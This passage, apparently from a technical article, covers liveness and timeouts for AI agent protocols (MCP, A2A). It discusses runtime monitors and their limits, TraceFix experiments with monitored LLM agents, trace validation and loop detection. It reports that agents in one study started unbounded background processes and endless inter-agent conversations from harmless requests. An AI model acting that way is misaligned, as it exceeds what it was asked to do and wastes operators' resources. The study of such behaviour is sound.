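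A timeout on each request does not protect the host here. The server can immediately answer the original call with a task and every later query with "working". No request times out, but the task never ends, so the host needs a deadline for the whole task.

Cancelling a task doesn't guarantee that it ends either. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". In A2A, the server attempts to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed".

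| Step | Level of obligation |
|---|---|
| MCP sender sets a timeout for every request | should |
| MCP sender restarts the timer on progress | may |
| MCP sender enforces a maximum despite progress | should |
| MCP server treats a closed HTTP response stream as cancellation | must |
| MCP server stops work on a cancelled request | should |
| MCP server acknowledges a request to cancel a task | must |
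| MCP server stops work on a cancelled task | none |
| A2A server cancels a task | an attempt only |

The host can therefore rely on its own decision to stop waiting, but not on the server's work having stopped.

A2A's definitions of sending a message, querying a task and cancelling one set no deadline for a task to reach a final state. One text of the A2A specification requires the first call to return immediately, while Ghumare describes a call that, by default, blocks until the task finishes or needs input. A host that sets a timeout on both the call and the task is safe in either case. Ghumare does give a limit of 10 to 30 seconds for a webhook, a message by which an agent reports a change to the client, but that limit applies to the delivery of one report, not to the task.

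Libraries add some protection. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a guide to MCP's C# library, describes a check for tasks that keep reporting that they need input after the client has supplied everything requested. After 60 such polls in a row, the client tries to cancel the task and reports an error. But the server suggests the polling interval, so this takes five minutes at 5-second intervals and two and a half days at one-hour intervals. The check also doesn't cover a task that stays in the working state. The caller should therefore set a deadline that doesn't depend on anything the server sends.

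Human approval is harder to fit into a deadline. The Model Context Protocol proposal *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* requires connection timeouts long enough for a person to answer, and adds that this delay "may be unbounded". No finite timeout can cover an unbounded delay, so a protocol can either accept that it may wait forever or treat silence as an answer after some time.

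### Redundant servers and random choices

With a timeout, the proof no longer depends on a server answering, but users still want an answer. If the host can query several servers, it can get one as long as at least one server is honest and reachable. This assumption is weaker than trusting one particular server, because an attacker would have to compromise or block every server to break it.

How much redundancy helps depends on whether the servers fail independently. Suppose each of two servers is unreachable 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unreachable 1% of the time. But if they share a provider that is down 5% of the time, and the rest of their failures are independent, both are unreachable about 5.3% of the time. An attacker who controls the host's only internet connection can block access to any number of servers.

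A dishonest server can also answer first. If the host can check an answer, for instance by verifying a trusted signature, it can discard bad answers and keep waiting for the rest. Otherwise it has to compare answers. If up to *f* servers may lie or stay silent, the host needs *f* + 1 matching answers to be sure that at least one comes from an honest server, and it needs 2*f* + 1 servers to be sure of receiving that many. Tolerating one bad server therefore takes three. Comparing answers works when a question has one right answer, but two honest language models will rarely write the same text. Sending an action to several servers is also risky, since two honest servers may both place the same order.

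Randomization helps against an attacker who has to guess. Suppose a host makes six attempts to reach either of two honest servers, and an attacker can block only one server at a time and must choose which before each attempt. The attacker can block all six attempts if the host follows a known order. If the host instead picks a server at random each time, each attempt has a one-half chance of succeeding, so the chance that all six fail is 1/64, or about 1.6%.

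The random choice has to stay secret until it is too late for an attacker to react. An attacker who sees which server the host contacts, or who can block both at once, can always prevent an answer. With a fixed number of attempts, randomization gives only a high probability of an answer. Proving that an answer comes with probability 1 requires allowing unlimited attempts, which would remove the deadline.

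### Treating the environment as an opponent

The proofs so far start with a protocol and look for assumptions under which it makes progress. Another approach is to determine what the host can achieve even if everyone else tries to stop it. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express such questions. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, describe its extension ATL\* as the dominant specification language in tools for verifying multi-agent systems. They know of no work that uses this kind of verification to check whether agents built on language models follow a negotiation protocol.

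The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇p means that the group A has a strategy that guarantees p eventually, whatever the others do. If A is empty, this is the same as AF p, and if A contains everyone, it is the same as EF p. ATL therefore covers the cases between inevitable and merely possible. In the running example, provided that everyone gets a turn:

- ⟨⟨host⟩⟩◇done is false, because the server may stay silent.
- ⟨⟨host, server⟩⟩◇done is false, because whoever controls the link may leave it down.
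- ⟨⟨host, server, link⟩⟩◇done is true.
- ⟨⟨host⟩⟩◇(done ∨ failed) is false in the original protocol and true once the host has Timeout.

The smallest group that makes a formula true consists of the parties that have to cooperate. But a strategy in the model may depend on facts that the real host can't see, such as whether the link is down or the server is just slow, though a timeout works without that knowledge.

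Synthesis goes further and constructs the strategy. The designer writes down assumptions about the environment and guarantees for the system, and a program searches for a controller that meets the guarantees in every run where the assumptions hold. If one exists, the specification is *realizable*. However, a controller can also satisfy the specification by making an assumption false, because the liveness guarantees then no longer apply.

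*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens. The researchers synthesised robot supervisors, which are programs that choose a robot's next action, such as moving or grasping, and then receive a report of whether it completed or failed. The environment determines the outcome, and if it made every attempt fail, many goals would be unreachable. The researchers therefore compared two ways of writing the liveness conditions.

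*Fair-Outcome* puts a fairness assumption on the environment. For each action that can fail, it assumes

□◇(active ⇒ completed in the next step)

This assumption is meant to ensure that repeated attempts eventually succeed, but it does not always guarantee this. In some of the tasks, the supervisor has to log each failure before it retries. The action is inactive during the logging step, so the implication is true there, and the environment can make every attempt fail without violating the assumption. The synthesiser correctly reported these specifications as unrealizable.

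The natural repair is a memory variable, *pending*, that becomes true when an attempt starts and stays true until one completes. The assumption becomes

□◇(pending ⇒ completed in the next step)

Logging a failure no longer satisfies the assumption, but the supervisor decides whether to try again. If it gives up after a failure, *pending* stays true and the action can never complete. The environment then can't satisfy the assumption, so the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal.

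*System-Goal* makes no fairness assumption and weakens the guarantee instead:

□◇(goal ∨ an attempt fails)

The supervisor must reach its goal if only finitely many attempts fail, but it need not if failures continue forever, even if some attempts succeed in between.

| Task | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with memory | System-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine with failures | controller | controller | controller |
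| River-crossing puzzle | unrealizable | controller | controller |
| Delivery robot | unrealizable | trap | controller |
| Delivery robot that must open doors | unrealizable | trap | controller |
| Quadcopter | controller | trap | controller |

"Trap" means that the synthesiser found a strategy, but one that can enter a cycle from which the goal is unreachable. For the simpler delivery robot, this happened in all 44 trials, which covered two action encodings with 22 variable orderings each. In one trap, the robot keeps trying to put an item down and never moves again. For the robot that must open doors, the Fair-Outcome results come from only one of the two encodings. System-Goal without the memory variable was the only option that gave working controllers for every task under both encodings.

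Conner and colleagues also tried requiring the supervisor to keep retrying while *pending* is true. Writing this as another liveness guarantee changed nothing, because breaking the environment's assumption cancels the new guarantee along with the old one. They suggest making retries a safety rule instead, with an explicit way to abandon an action.

Two checks helped find the problem. One, run before synthesis, tests whether the system can force an assumption to fail, and the other, run afterwards, looks for traps in the strategy. Even if both checks pass, the strategy may still run forever without reaching its goal, because the environment can keep causing failures.

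The quadcopter needed no memory variable under Fair-Outcome because its goal was "finished or failed". Changing the goal in the same way repairs the running example. All the supervisors also relied on timeouts. The synthesis assumes that every action eventually reports an outcome, so the software that runs an action has to report a failure when time runs out. Even a synthesised controller therefore depends on a local timer that somebody has to implement and test. Likewise, a host synthesised under the assumption that a pending call eventually gets an answer must not be able to avoid its obligations by refusing to resend the call.

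### What the timeout should trigger

After a timeout, the host doesn't know whether the server carried out the request. It can safely repeat a weather query, but retrying a payment could pay twice if the server paid just before the deadline. The host could attach an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated order, but this works only if the server checks it. The host should therefore record a timed-out payment as "outcome unknown" instead of "failed" until it learns the result. An MCP client may stop tracking a task as soon as it requests cancellation, but a client that ordered a payment should keep checking, because the task may still complete.

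If a host asks for permission and gets no answer in time, the safest default is usually to refuse. Suppose a person has ten minutes to approve the deletion of some files. If silence counts as approval, an attacker can get the files deleted by keeping that person busy, which turns an attack on progress into a safety violation. Treating silence as refusal preserves the invariant "no deletion without approval" no matter how long the person takes.

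Refusal by default still lets the same attacker block every legitimate deletion. Each request gets a decision within ten minutes, so the bounded-response property holds even though no useful work gets done. A second approver and a limit on requests per sender make the attack harder. The host should also record timeouts separately from refusals by a person, because a sudden rise in timeouts may be a sign of an attack.

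An agent has to stop by default when messages are lost. If it runs until a stop message arrives, an attacker can keep it running by dropping that message. If its permission expires every five minutes unless someone renews it, dropping the renewals stops the agent. Expiry also limits the damage from a stolen credential, provided that the thief can't renew it and the server that checks the expiry time has a correct clock. However, it reduces availability, since anyone who can block renewals can stop honest agents.

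Stopping isn't always safe either. The quadcopter supervisor ends its run if planning fails on the ground, but starts a landing if the drone fails to follow its route in the air. The drone lost track of its position several times during test flights, and each time the supervisor logged the failure and landed the drone. After a failed take-off, the supervisor prompts an operator to say whether the drone is in the air after all. That prompt also needs a deadline, and a default that is safe both on the ground and in the air.

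## Comparing running agents with the verified model

A proof about a protocol covers running agents only if they follow the protocol, and a language model may skip a step, repeat one or wait for the wrong message. Xia and colleagues had language models carry out the protocols that TraceFix had written and checked, and measured how often the runs stalled.

### From a task description to running agents

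Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, the channels between them, and the messages each channel may carry. Xia and colleagues call this list the topology. Claude then writes one process per agent in PlusCal, a notation that looks like program code and translates into TLA+. TLC searches for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread when all agents have finished. If TLC finds a fault, Claude receives the run that led to it and edits the processes, but does not change the topology.

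All 48 protocols in the benchmark eventually passed, 30 (62.5%) at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 were for deadlocks, five for searches that took too long, three for syntax errors and one for unread messages. The nine tasks that use only locks all passed at the first attempt. Taking locks in alphabetical order prevents circular waiting, and language models have learned this rule well.

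In one of the hardest tasks, seven agents produce a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The data analyst quit after serving each researcher's initial request. The reviewer then asked one researcher for a revision, and the researcher sent the analyst a new request, which the analyst would never read. The researcher was waiting for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. In the repaired protocol, the analyst keeps working until every researcher reports that it has finished. The reviewer could also quit too early and needed a similar repair. TLC then explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

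TraceFix copies each agent's verified process into that agent's prompt. While the agents run, a monitor rejects any operation on a channel or lock that is not in the topology, and any message the channel is not allowed to carry. The monitor does not check the order of steps. In the running example, such a monitor would accept a host that asks ten times in a row, or one that never reads the answer.

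### Stalls in verified protocols

Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the agents:

- *Monitor*: the agents get the verified prompts, and the monitor checks their operations.
- *Prompts only*: the agents get the same prompts and tools, but nothing checks their operations against the topology.
- *Mediator*: a program carries out all lock and channel operations for the agents, so they cannot break the coordination rules.
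- *Chat only*: the agents share a chat room and have no locks, channels or protocol.

With gpt-5-mini as the agents' model, each set-up had 432 runs, covering 48 tasks, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions. The last column below follows from the two before it and is a minimum because a run might meet every objective and then deadlock.

| Set-up | Average share of objectives met | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met | Neither |
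|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 89.4% | 8.8% | 81.5% | at least 9.7% |
| Prompts only | 86.2% | 21.1% | 69.7% | at least 9.2% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 4.5% | 44.7% | at least 50.8% |
| Chat only | 75.0% | 32.6% | 29.3% | at least 38.1% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks, yet it finished little more than half as many tasks as the monitor. When a tool failed unexpectedly, agents under the monitor could try something else, but the mediator could not adapt, so the run ended with some objectives unmet. Such a run is neither a deadlock nor a livelock, even though the user doesn't get the result. The deadlock rate is therefore a poor measure of success. Similarly, a host that cancels every sub-task satisfies TL1, which requires every sub-task to terminate.

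The mediator's strictness was more useful with a weaker model. When gpt-5-nano replaced gpt-5-mini, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or the mediator and by 30 to 36 points in the other two set-ups. As a result, the mediator overtook the prompts-only set-up. The monitor rejected 2,350 operations with gpt-5-nano, compared with 1,354 with gpt-5-mini, or about five per run instead of three.

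Both the monitor and the prompts-only set-up use verified protocols, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of verification. To do that, Xia and colleagues kept the monitor and, for 15 tasks, compared a protocol that had failed TLC's checks with one that had passed. Over 270 runs, verification cut the rate of deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1% and raised average completion from 72.6% to 82.1%. The gap was smallest in runs without injected faults.

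About one run in seven still stalled, although TLC had found no deadlock in the protocol. Some of these runs may be livelocks, which TLC did not look for. In the main experiment, the researchers attribute the deadlocks that remained under the monitor to agents taking steps out of order. They suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's place in its process. This would catch wrong steps without ensuring that agents take the right ones. The monitor also does not enforce fairness, so an agent can stop taking steps altogether.

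Counting deadlocks in a few runs can also miss a flaw. In one of the 15 tasks, the failed protocol let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and the build program hold the server while waiting for the repository. The agents never deadlocked in nine runs, but their average completion fell to 79.2% with one injected fault and 70.8% with two, while the verified protocol stayed at 100%.

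The test software injects faults at a set rate or into the first few decisions of a run. This tests whether agents recover from accidental faults, but an attacker would time faults to do the most harm, for example just before another agent quits.

The guarantee can also weaken during repair. When TLC ran out of time, Claude sometimes simplified the branches and retries in the protocol, which can remove behaviour that the task needs. TLC's result then holds only for the simpler protocol. In the paired comparison, verification gave mixed results on the tasks where Claude had simplified the protocol, and on one of them it made no difference.

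### What a monitor can enforce

A better monitor could enforce the order of steps, but no monitor that works only by stopping a program can enforce liveness. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved this for any monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one. The proof has three parts:

1. The monitor sees only the current run, so the policy has to judge each run by itself.
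2. The monitor cannot see the future, and the program may end at any moment. If a partial run is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor has to prevent it, even if later steps would have put it right.
3. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. In the running example, a monitor can enforce *no unasked answer* by halting the host before it accepts such an answer. But if the monitor halts a host that is waiting, *waiting leads to done* fails. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but the seller can obey by doing nothing.

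A monitor of this kind cannot enforce every safety property, either. It cannot enforce "nobody waits more than 30 seconds", because time keeps passing after it halts the program. It could enforce a limit of 30 program steps, since a halted program takes no steps. Enforcing a limit in seconds requires something that acts when the time is up, as Timeout does.

When TraceFix's monitor rejects an operation, it lets the agent try another instead of halting the agent. Schneider considered this option and found that it does not let a monitor enforce any additional policies.

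Monitors that can hold back actions and insert new ones can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give the example of a liveness property requiring a program that takes any action to eventually write an audit record. The monitor holds back every action while telling the program that it succeeded, then releases them all once the program writes the record. If the program never writes it, no actions take effect outside the monitor, and the policy allows a run with no actions.

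This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, where an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. These include every safety property and some liveness properties, but not "whatever the program opens, it eventually closes". If a program always opens the next file before closing the previous one, every file eventually gets closed, but after the start at least one is always open, so the monitor would hold back everything forever. "Every call gets a response" has the same problem when calls overlap.

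Holding back actions also fails when the program needs a real result to continue. If a monitor holds back an email, for example, the program can't get a reply to it. Most tool calls have this problem because the agent reads the result before choosing its next step. The method therefore suits a batch of file edits better than a web search.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor in the host can prevent Ask but can only observe Cut. It could insert Timeout, since that is the host's own action, but inserting Answer would mean forging one.

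### Checking a log against the model

A monitor cannot force a remote server or a language model to make progress, so operators have to measure whether each one does. It helps to check first that the model allows the logged runs. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*. The program logs its steps and the changes they make to the model's variables, and TLC searches for a run of the model that matches the log. They found discrepancies in every program they tried.

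Suppose the log of the running example contains Ask, Cut and Answer, in that order. This run is impossible in the model, because Answer can occur only when the link is up. The host may have failed to log a Restore. Or the answer may have reached the host's machine before the link went down, in which case the model wrongly represents an answer as a single instantaneous step.

A log need not record every variable. TLC tries all possible values for the missing ones and accepts the log if at least one run of the model matches it. Recording less detail therefore makes a log easier to produce, but also makes TLC more likely to accept it. Cirstea and colleagues leave out liveness because their logs are finite.

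*Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists fields that an agent's log should contain. Each session has an identifier and, if another session started it, the identifier of that parent. Each tool call has one entry before it runs and another, with the same call number, after it finishes. If the second entry is missing, either the call has not returned or the entry was lost.

A call can return without having done its work. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested commands that ask a question before they act, such as whether to delete a file. When the software running the agent gave the commands no input, 18 of 156 reported success without making the requested change. When it gave them a terminal at which nobody typed, 123 of 125 waited until the test ended them. A log should therefore record both the status the command returned and whether the requested change happened.

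One tool queries the operating system for what each process is waiting for, which helps distinguish a blocked command from a slow one. It recognised 85% of 120 commands that were waiting for input and raised no false alarms on 119 others that were not. A simple rule that kills any command after one second without output killed 82 of those 119.

Yang and colleagues also used TLC to check the order in which their tool delivers keystrokes and interrupts commands. In the wrong order, an agent's queued command could be taken as the answer to a question the agent has not seen. In one test without the tool, the harness typed a queued `cd` command into a script that was asking for confirmation, and the script rebuilt a database. The TLA+ model violated five of seven properties without the ordering rules and none with them. TLC also confirmed that replies, interruptions and new commands remained possible,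 so the rules do not achieve safety by blocking everything. In tests with real processes, removing the rules reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders.

### Testing a fairness assumption

By definition, no finite log can refute an unbounded liveness property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) considers monitors that can return "true", "false" or "unknown". For "every request is eventually acknowledged", they always return "unknown", because no finite log can confirm the property either. A finite log cannot settle fairness assumptions for the same reason. Strong fairness for Answer may still hold after the link has come back a thousand times without an answer, and a thousand prompt answers do not prove it.

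We can use a log to test a stronger claim that includes numbers. For strong fairness of Answer, we can count how many chances the server misses before it answers a request, where a chance is a period in which the link stays up long enough for a normal reply. Suppose we claim that the server answers at each chance with probability at least 0.5, whatever happened before. The probability that it misses the first 20 chances is then at most about one in a million, so finding such a request in the log would be strong evidence against the claim.

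This requires logging when an action was possible as well as when it happened.

| Assumption | When the action was possible | When it happened | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fairness for Answer | Times when a request was open and the link up | Response with the request's number, marked as answer or error | Chances missed per request |
| Weak fairness for Restore | Time the link went down | Time it came back | Length of outages |
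| Weak fairness for Timeout | Time the limit expired | Time the host stopped waiting | Lateness of the timer |
| Reviewer gives a verdict | Time of each submission | Verdict, with draft and round number | Delay per round, approval rate by round |
| Person decides | Time the request reached the approver | Decision, or expiry without one | Share left undecided |

Regular test messages to the server and to another machine on the same route help the host distinguish a broken link from a silent server.

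Requests that are still open when the log ends are the most likely to reveal a stall, and leaving them out can inflate the success rate. Suppose a log contains 1,000 requests, of which 970 were answered within the 30-second limit, 10 were answered later, and 20 have been open for more than 30 seconds. The success rate is 97%, but leaving out the open requests would raise it to 99%.

Even if 300 independent requests all got an answer in time, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If nobody attacked the system while the log was running, the results are not evidence of how it behaves under attack.

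Whether a log can refute a claim about response time also depends on the statistic. A single response slower than a claimed maximum refutes that claim. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) points out that no finite log can refute a claim about the long-run average, because later requests can always raise or lower the average.

### Loops and stalls in deployed agents

Few measurements from real use exist so far. Yang and colleagues analysed three months of logs from 107 Claude Code sessions by six developers at one company. Of 52,953 shell calls, 81 ran into a time limit, which is 0.15% of calls but about three for every four sessions. At least 27 of the 81 were loops that the agent wrote to wait for something else, such as a build. The agents also issued 2,910 commands just to check whether a process was still alive.

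The researchers found more unfinished calls in public records of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The rate depended heavily on how the software connected the agent to the shell. With plain pipes, 0.7% of calls had not returned when the software recorded the result, and 8.5% of runs had at least one such call. With a terminal multiplexer, which keeps a terminal open between commands, the rates were 6.0% and 56.1%. These figures include long jobs that were still making progress, so they overstate how often calls stalled.

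Inactivity is weak evidence that an agent has stalled. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 24 hours of records from three deployed applications, including a coding agent with 35,037 sessions. Sessions spent far more time idle than working, partly because they were waiting for a user to think or to approve something. An alarm triggered by ten minutes of inactivity would therefore flag many sessions that were only waiting for a user, unless the log showed whether the agent or the user was due to act next.

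Repetition is a better sign that an agent is stuck. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated when an agent takes the same action in the same state for at least the third time. On three benchmarks with 334 tasks in total, one model repeated steps in 159 tasks and failed 135 of those. It completed the other 24, so an agent that repeats steps is not always stuck.

Some agents already check for repeated tool calls. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares each tool call with earlier ones. When the same call with the same arguments appears a third time, the software skips it and prompts the language model to try something else. If the call comes back after that, the software asks the user whether to continue. The developers added this check because agents kept trying to read files that did not exist, and a general step limit was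 too coarse to catch the problem. The rule against a third identical call is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. But the rule misses loops in which the arguments change slightly each time, and it interrupts an agent that is sensibly repeating a call to check on a long build.

Agents can also keep each other from stopping. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system fell into conversations that consumed resources without end. They also started background processes with no stopping condition in response to harmless requests. Of the 68 unbounded loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed in source code, 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. Their scan does not show how often such loops fail to stop in practice.

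A much larger collection of logs could help answer that. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains 635,886 sessions of agents working on public GitHub repositories, with 28.5 million tool calls and their results. It includes sessions that ended in an error, which earlier collections often lacked. The paper does not report how many sessions stalled, and nearly all the sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot. Still, anyone can now count repeated calls and unfinished sessions in these logs, and compare the sessions that looped with those that led to an accepted change.
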